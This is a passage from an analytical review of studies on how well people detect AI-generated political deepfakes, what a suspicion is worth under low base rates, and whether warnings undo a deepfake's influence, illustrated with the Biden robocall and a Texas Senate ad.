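| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.8 |

Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24% of the real clips as fake. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% "near chance", but the benchmark for fakes alone is the 24% false alarm rate, not 50%, and viewers caught more than twice that share. Their accuracy over real and fake clips together was 64%, and d′ was about 0.8. (The results for individual generators give a total of 51.1% of fakes caught, slightly below the published figure, but that hardly changes d′.) The comparison between collections is more informative, because the same people judged all three under the same conditions and did clearly worse on the new clips.

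Detection rates also differed widely between generators. Viewers caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine and 75.2% of those from Wan 2.6, but 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1 and only 25.2% of those from the image-to-video version of LTX 2.3. The LTX figure is practically the same as the false alarm rate, which Shykula and colleagues rightly use as the benchmark here, and they conclude that people could not tell these clips from real footage. Three of the nine software detectors often could. Given a random LTX clip and a random real clip, each would rate the LTX clip as more likely to be fake about 80% of the time.

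For the three image-to-video generators combined, the hit rate was 35% and d′ was about 0.3, compared with 58% and 0.9 for text-to-video. This difference matters for political fakes. A clip made only from a written description shows someone who fits the description, so anyone who wants to imitate a particular politician is likely to start from a real picture.

Even so, the test differed from watching a political speech in ways that probably made it harder. The clips were silent, so viewers could not judge the voice or notice lips that didn't match it. They lasted five seconds, while the presidential speeches averaged 21 seconds, and image-to-video clips tend to drift further from the starting picture as they run. Most of the speakers were strangers to the viewers. Familiar speakers appeared mainly in the official statements, and none of the fakes in that category came from the four commercial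 generators because the platform's terms restricted such videos.

Silent video in Experiment 3 also gave a d′ of about 0.8, using longer, subtitled clips of two very familiar men. The DF26 average is therefore no evidence that political video has become harder to judge since 2023. The image-to-video results are more worrying, but nobody has yet tested those generators on well-known politicians with matching speech.

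### Whether sound and pictures together still help

Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated content combining video, audio and text appears easier to detect than text or audio alone. They cite no study for this claim. It agrees with the results of Groh and colleagues, but the newest fakes in those experiments date from 2023.

Later evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. Müller and Choong tested only sound, and Shykula and colleagues tested only silent pictures. A review of 56 studies, which Müller and Choong summarise, suggests the opposite. People detected audio fakes best, at 62%, compared with 55.5% across all media. But the review pooled studies that used different fakes, so poor fake voices in some of them could explain that ranking. Groh and colleagues presented the same speeches in every form.

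Experiment 4 suggests that the advantage of video over sound alone will disappear if the pictures become good enough.

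## Noticing fakes unprompted, and how much a suspicion is worth

People taking a detection test know that some clips are fake, but people scrolling through a phone usually aren't thinking about that. An eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), suggests that people start to watch differently as soon as they know videos can be fake. Experiment 5 therefore measured how often people suspect a fake when nobody has raised the subject.

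### What people noticed without being asked

Groh and colleagues told the 200 participants only that they would see quotes, audio and video of the kind that might appear on social media. They used an ordinary survey platform because the name of their own website, Detect Fakes, would have revealed the study's purpose. After each of ten speeches, participants wrote what came to mind.

| Modality | Fakes suspected | Real speeches suspected | d′ |
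|---|---|---|---|
| Video with audio | 32.4% | 6.0% | 1.1 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.2 |
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.2 |

Each percentage comes from roughly 250 answers, so chance could explain the small gaps for audio and transcripts, but not the one for video. In Experiment 3, where people had to answer "Real" or "Fake", d′ was about 1.5 for video and 0.9 for audio. Sound alone evidently helped people who were checking for fakes much more than it helped people who weren't.

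The direct question also made people much more willing to call something fake. In Experiment 2, viewers identified 72% of the fake videos with synthetic voices, more than twice the share that drew suspicion in Experiment 5. But some people who wrote nothing about fakery may have had doubts and chosen to write about gun control instead.

One of the three researchers who classified the answers found suspicion in 22% of them, twice as often as either of the other two. That researcher presumably accounts for the weak agreement on transcripts, where two of the three pairs of researchers had a kappa below 0.40. The other two researchers could outvote the first, so the final classification is probably more reliable than those figures suggest.

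The readers also had to separate doubt that a politician said something from doubt that what he said was true. One participant wrote, "If what he says were true then that would be a very beneficial thing", which only one reader counted as suspicion. It is unclear from the article whether the readers knew which speeches were fabricated, which could have influenced them in borderline cases.

Groh and colleagues consider this experiment much closer to social media than their others, and conclude that many people pay attention to authenticity without prompting. But the 30-second minimum and the written answer made it more demanding than scrolling, and participants were paid and had promised to concentrate. Even so, two-thirds of the fake videos drew no suspicion. The share of unsuspected fakes would probably be higher on a phone, where people can swipe past a clip after a few seconds.

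Each participant also saw a blatant deepfake in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and 86.5% of the answers about it voiced suspicion. Seeing it first rather than last raised correct suspicion of the other fakes by 7.4 percentage points (p = 0.057) and false suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 points (p = 0.001). False suspicion averaged about 6% overall, so it must have roughly tripled, from about 3% to 9%, while correct suspicion rose by only about half, from 14% to 21%. The result shows more suspicion rather than better judgment, though Groh and colleagues take it as support for research in which lessons about misinformation helped people to recognise it.

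### When most of the speeches are fake

In Experiment 3, participants who saw 16 fakes among 20 speeches were less likely to call a speech fake than those who saw 4. The difference was 5.8 points for fabricated speeches and 7.2 points for real ones. The group that saw more fakes therefore did worse on fakes and better on real speeches, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The share of fakes seems to have changed people's bias but not their ability to tell fake speeches from real ones.

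Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes, so they answer "fake" less readily than they would in a more balanced test. The totals fit that explanation. By a rough estimate from the pooled figures, participants called about 40% of the items fake when 20% were, and about 55% when 80% were. They seem to have answered as though the mix were more even than it was.

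### What a suspicion is worth

Fakes are much rarer outside tests than in them. Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false news of all kinds makes up well under 1% of news. When nearly all clips are real, even people who rarely mistake a real clip for a fake will wrongly suspect many more real clips than they will correctly identify fakes.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a clip is fake, given that someone suspects it. If b is the base rate, H the share of fakes that people suspect and F the share of real clips that they suspect, then

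P(fake | suspected) = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F].

For video, if 1% of clips are fake, this is

(0.01 × 0.324) / (0.01 × 0.324 + 0.99 × 0.060) = 0.00324 / 0.06264 ≈ 5%.

If 100 out of 10,000 videos were fake, people would suspect about 32 of the fakes and 594 of the 9,900 real ones. So about 95% of the suspected videos would be real.

| Modality | Suspected items that are fake, if 1% of all items are | If 20% of all items are |
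|---|---|---|
| Video with audio | 5.2% | 57% |
| Audio | 1.5% | 27% |
| Transcript | 1.5% | 28% |

The base rates of 1% and 20% are illustrative, and nobody has measured the share of fakes among the political clips that people see. The right rate also depends on where a clip comes from. It should be higher for a clip from an anonymous account in the last week of a campaign than for one from a broadcaster's live coverage.

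In Experiment 5, people were 5.4 times as likely to suspect a fake video as a real one. If 1% of videos are fake, a suspicion raises the chance that a video is fake from 1% to about 5%, which is a good reason to look for another source but not to conclude that the video is fake. A suspicion about audio hardly changes the odds. At the same 1% base rate, people would have to be more than 99 times as likely to suspect a fake clip as a real one for their suspicions to be right more often than wrong.

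Asking people directly doesn't solve this problem. Viewers in Experiment 2 correctly identified 72% of the fakes with synthetic voices, but also judged 14% of the real presidential clips to be fake. That ratio is also about five to one, so if 1% of clips were fake, their suspicions would be right about 5% of the time. They would catch more fakes, but they would also mistake more real clips for fakes.

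The calculation also assumes that H and F stay the same when fakes are rare. In Experiment 3, people were more likely to call a real speech fake when there were fewer fakes. If the same happens outside a test, a suspicion is worth even less than calculated here.

### Doubts about authentic videos

False suspicion could become more common as people see more AI-generated material. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, an MIT study by Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), 100 people first watched either AI-generated videos with a clear disclosure or human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the authenticity of the later ones, less confidence in their judgments and less social connectedness.

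Every video in the second phase was human-made, so the extra doubt was misplaced, and the study couldn't test whether the same people would also have caught more fakes. The study was also small, relied on self-reports, and measured the effect of a single session. But its finding is consistent with the priming result in Experiment 5 and with the fall in accuracy on real recordings that Müller and Choong reported, though that fall may have other causes.

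### Recognising a fake and being influenced by it

Detecting a fake doesn't determine whether people believe its message, change their opinion of the politician or share the clip. Groh and colleagues note that someone could, in principle, tell true items from false ones very accurately and still tend to believe the false ones. They also cite research in which people could judge headlines well but shared false ones anyway because they weren't thinking about accuracy. In another study they cite, considering whether to share a story made people worse at judging whether it was true. Wittenberg and colleagues found that genuine political videos can make people believe an event happened without changing their attitudes much.

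In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake still influences people who know it is fake. Their first experiment, with 175 people, used a hidden-camera video of John Carter, a fictional local official, appearing to admit that he took a bribe. One group received an explicit warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group received no warning and watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

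Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average was 0.87 after the deepfake and −0.40 in the control group. Of the 75 people who received the warning, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. (The 52 apparently include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether it was a deepfake.)

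A second experiment added a group that watched the deepfake without a warning. Their average guilt rating was 2.14, compared with 0.62 for people who received the warning and −0.29 for the control group. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, though each group had fewer than 50 people. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seems to confess to eating a burger, gave similar results. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the video.

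In the second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also tried a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It lowered ratings of guilt about as much as the specific warning did, without making people more likely to think the video was fake. The reminder also lowered guilt ratings for a real video of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings, which may make people cynical about authentic videos.

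The main weakness of these experiments is that Carter is fictional. Participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed, so some may have treated the video as part of the story rather than as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same basic result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a fictional politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but belief remained higher than among people who had only read about the accident. Even when a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, the video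 kept about half of its effect.

The warning in these studies appeared by itself before the video, for at least five seconds in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, so participants had to notice it. People could easily miss a small label on a social media post. However, the accident story included no other suspect, which may have led people to keep relying on the accusation. Neither research team tested the same confession or accusation as text. Their results therefore show that a false claim can still influence people after a warning, but not that its influence lasts longer when the claim is on video.

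In research led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and reported by PsyPost, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake. Sharing may be harder to influence than belief. Clark and Lewandowsky cite *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which found that labels made people believe AI-generated content less but hardly changed how likely they said they were to engage with it.

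### Two election fakes

The people who received the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire could judge it only by the voice and the message. They couldn't look for badly matched lips, and a telephone line removes some of the detail that might expose a synthetic voice. The audio results in Experiment 5 suggest that few people in that position would suspect a fake from the voice alone.

The message itself was a better clue, because a president seeking re-election has little reason to tell voters to skip a primary. The experiments used presidential speeches designed to make this sort of clue unhelpful, so they may understate how many people would doubt a call like this one. However, a listener would have to think about the request and not just recognise the voice.

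An advertisement from the 2026 Senate race in Texas gave voters many more clues. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, used an AI-generated face and voice to imitate his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. According to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), the fake Talarico opens with "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" and calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". A narrator then calls Talarico wrong for Texas, and Paxton says on screen that he approved the message.

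Viewers could tell from the ending that the clip was an attack by an opponent, but not that the footage was synthetic, since attack advertisements often use real footage. Knowing Talarico's past remarks could even have misled them, because a viewer who recognised a genuine quotation might reasonably have taken it as a sign that the video was authentic. He had said that God is nonbinary, later explaining that he meant God transcends gender, and had called himself a Christian who hates Christianity. The advertisement combined such remarks into a speech he never gave, and Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that it changed some of the wording. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that some of the statements lacked their original context.

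Walker quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who warns that viewers may keep negative feelings about a politician even when they recognise an advertisement as synthetic. The law professor Nate Persily worries more that dishonest politicians will dismiss real recordings as deepfakes. The experiments on warnings make O'Connor's concern plausible, but nobody has shown how the Paxton advertisement affected voters.

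Texas law did little to help viewers. A bill that would have required political advertisements to disclose their use of AI never became law, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The state's 2019 deepfake law requires proof of intent and covers only videos distributed within 30 days of an election, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*. Paxton's advertisement was out by 9 September, almost eight weeks before the vote.

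A label with only the words "AI-generated" would also omit much of what viewers needed to know. Groh and colleagues suggest studying warnings that specify which part of a clip seems fabricated, so that people know whether to examine the words, the voice or the picture. For the robocall, such a label could identify the voice as synthetic and add that Biden never recorded the message. For the Paxton advertisement, it would have to state that the face and voice were synthetic and that only some of the words were Talarico's.

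Something close to this has already appeared on X. In an earlier, different advertisement from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), an AI-generated Talarico read out his own social media posts. The Dallas Express (2026) reports that X added a note that the voice and likeness were synthetic but the statements were real. An experimental AI system had proposed the note. A label like this is more accurate than a general warning, but it could also strengthen an attack by confirming that the quotations are genuine. The warnings that Clark and Lewandowsky and Spearing and colleagues tested applied to whole videos, so it is unknown whether more specific ones would work better.
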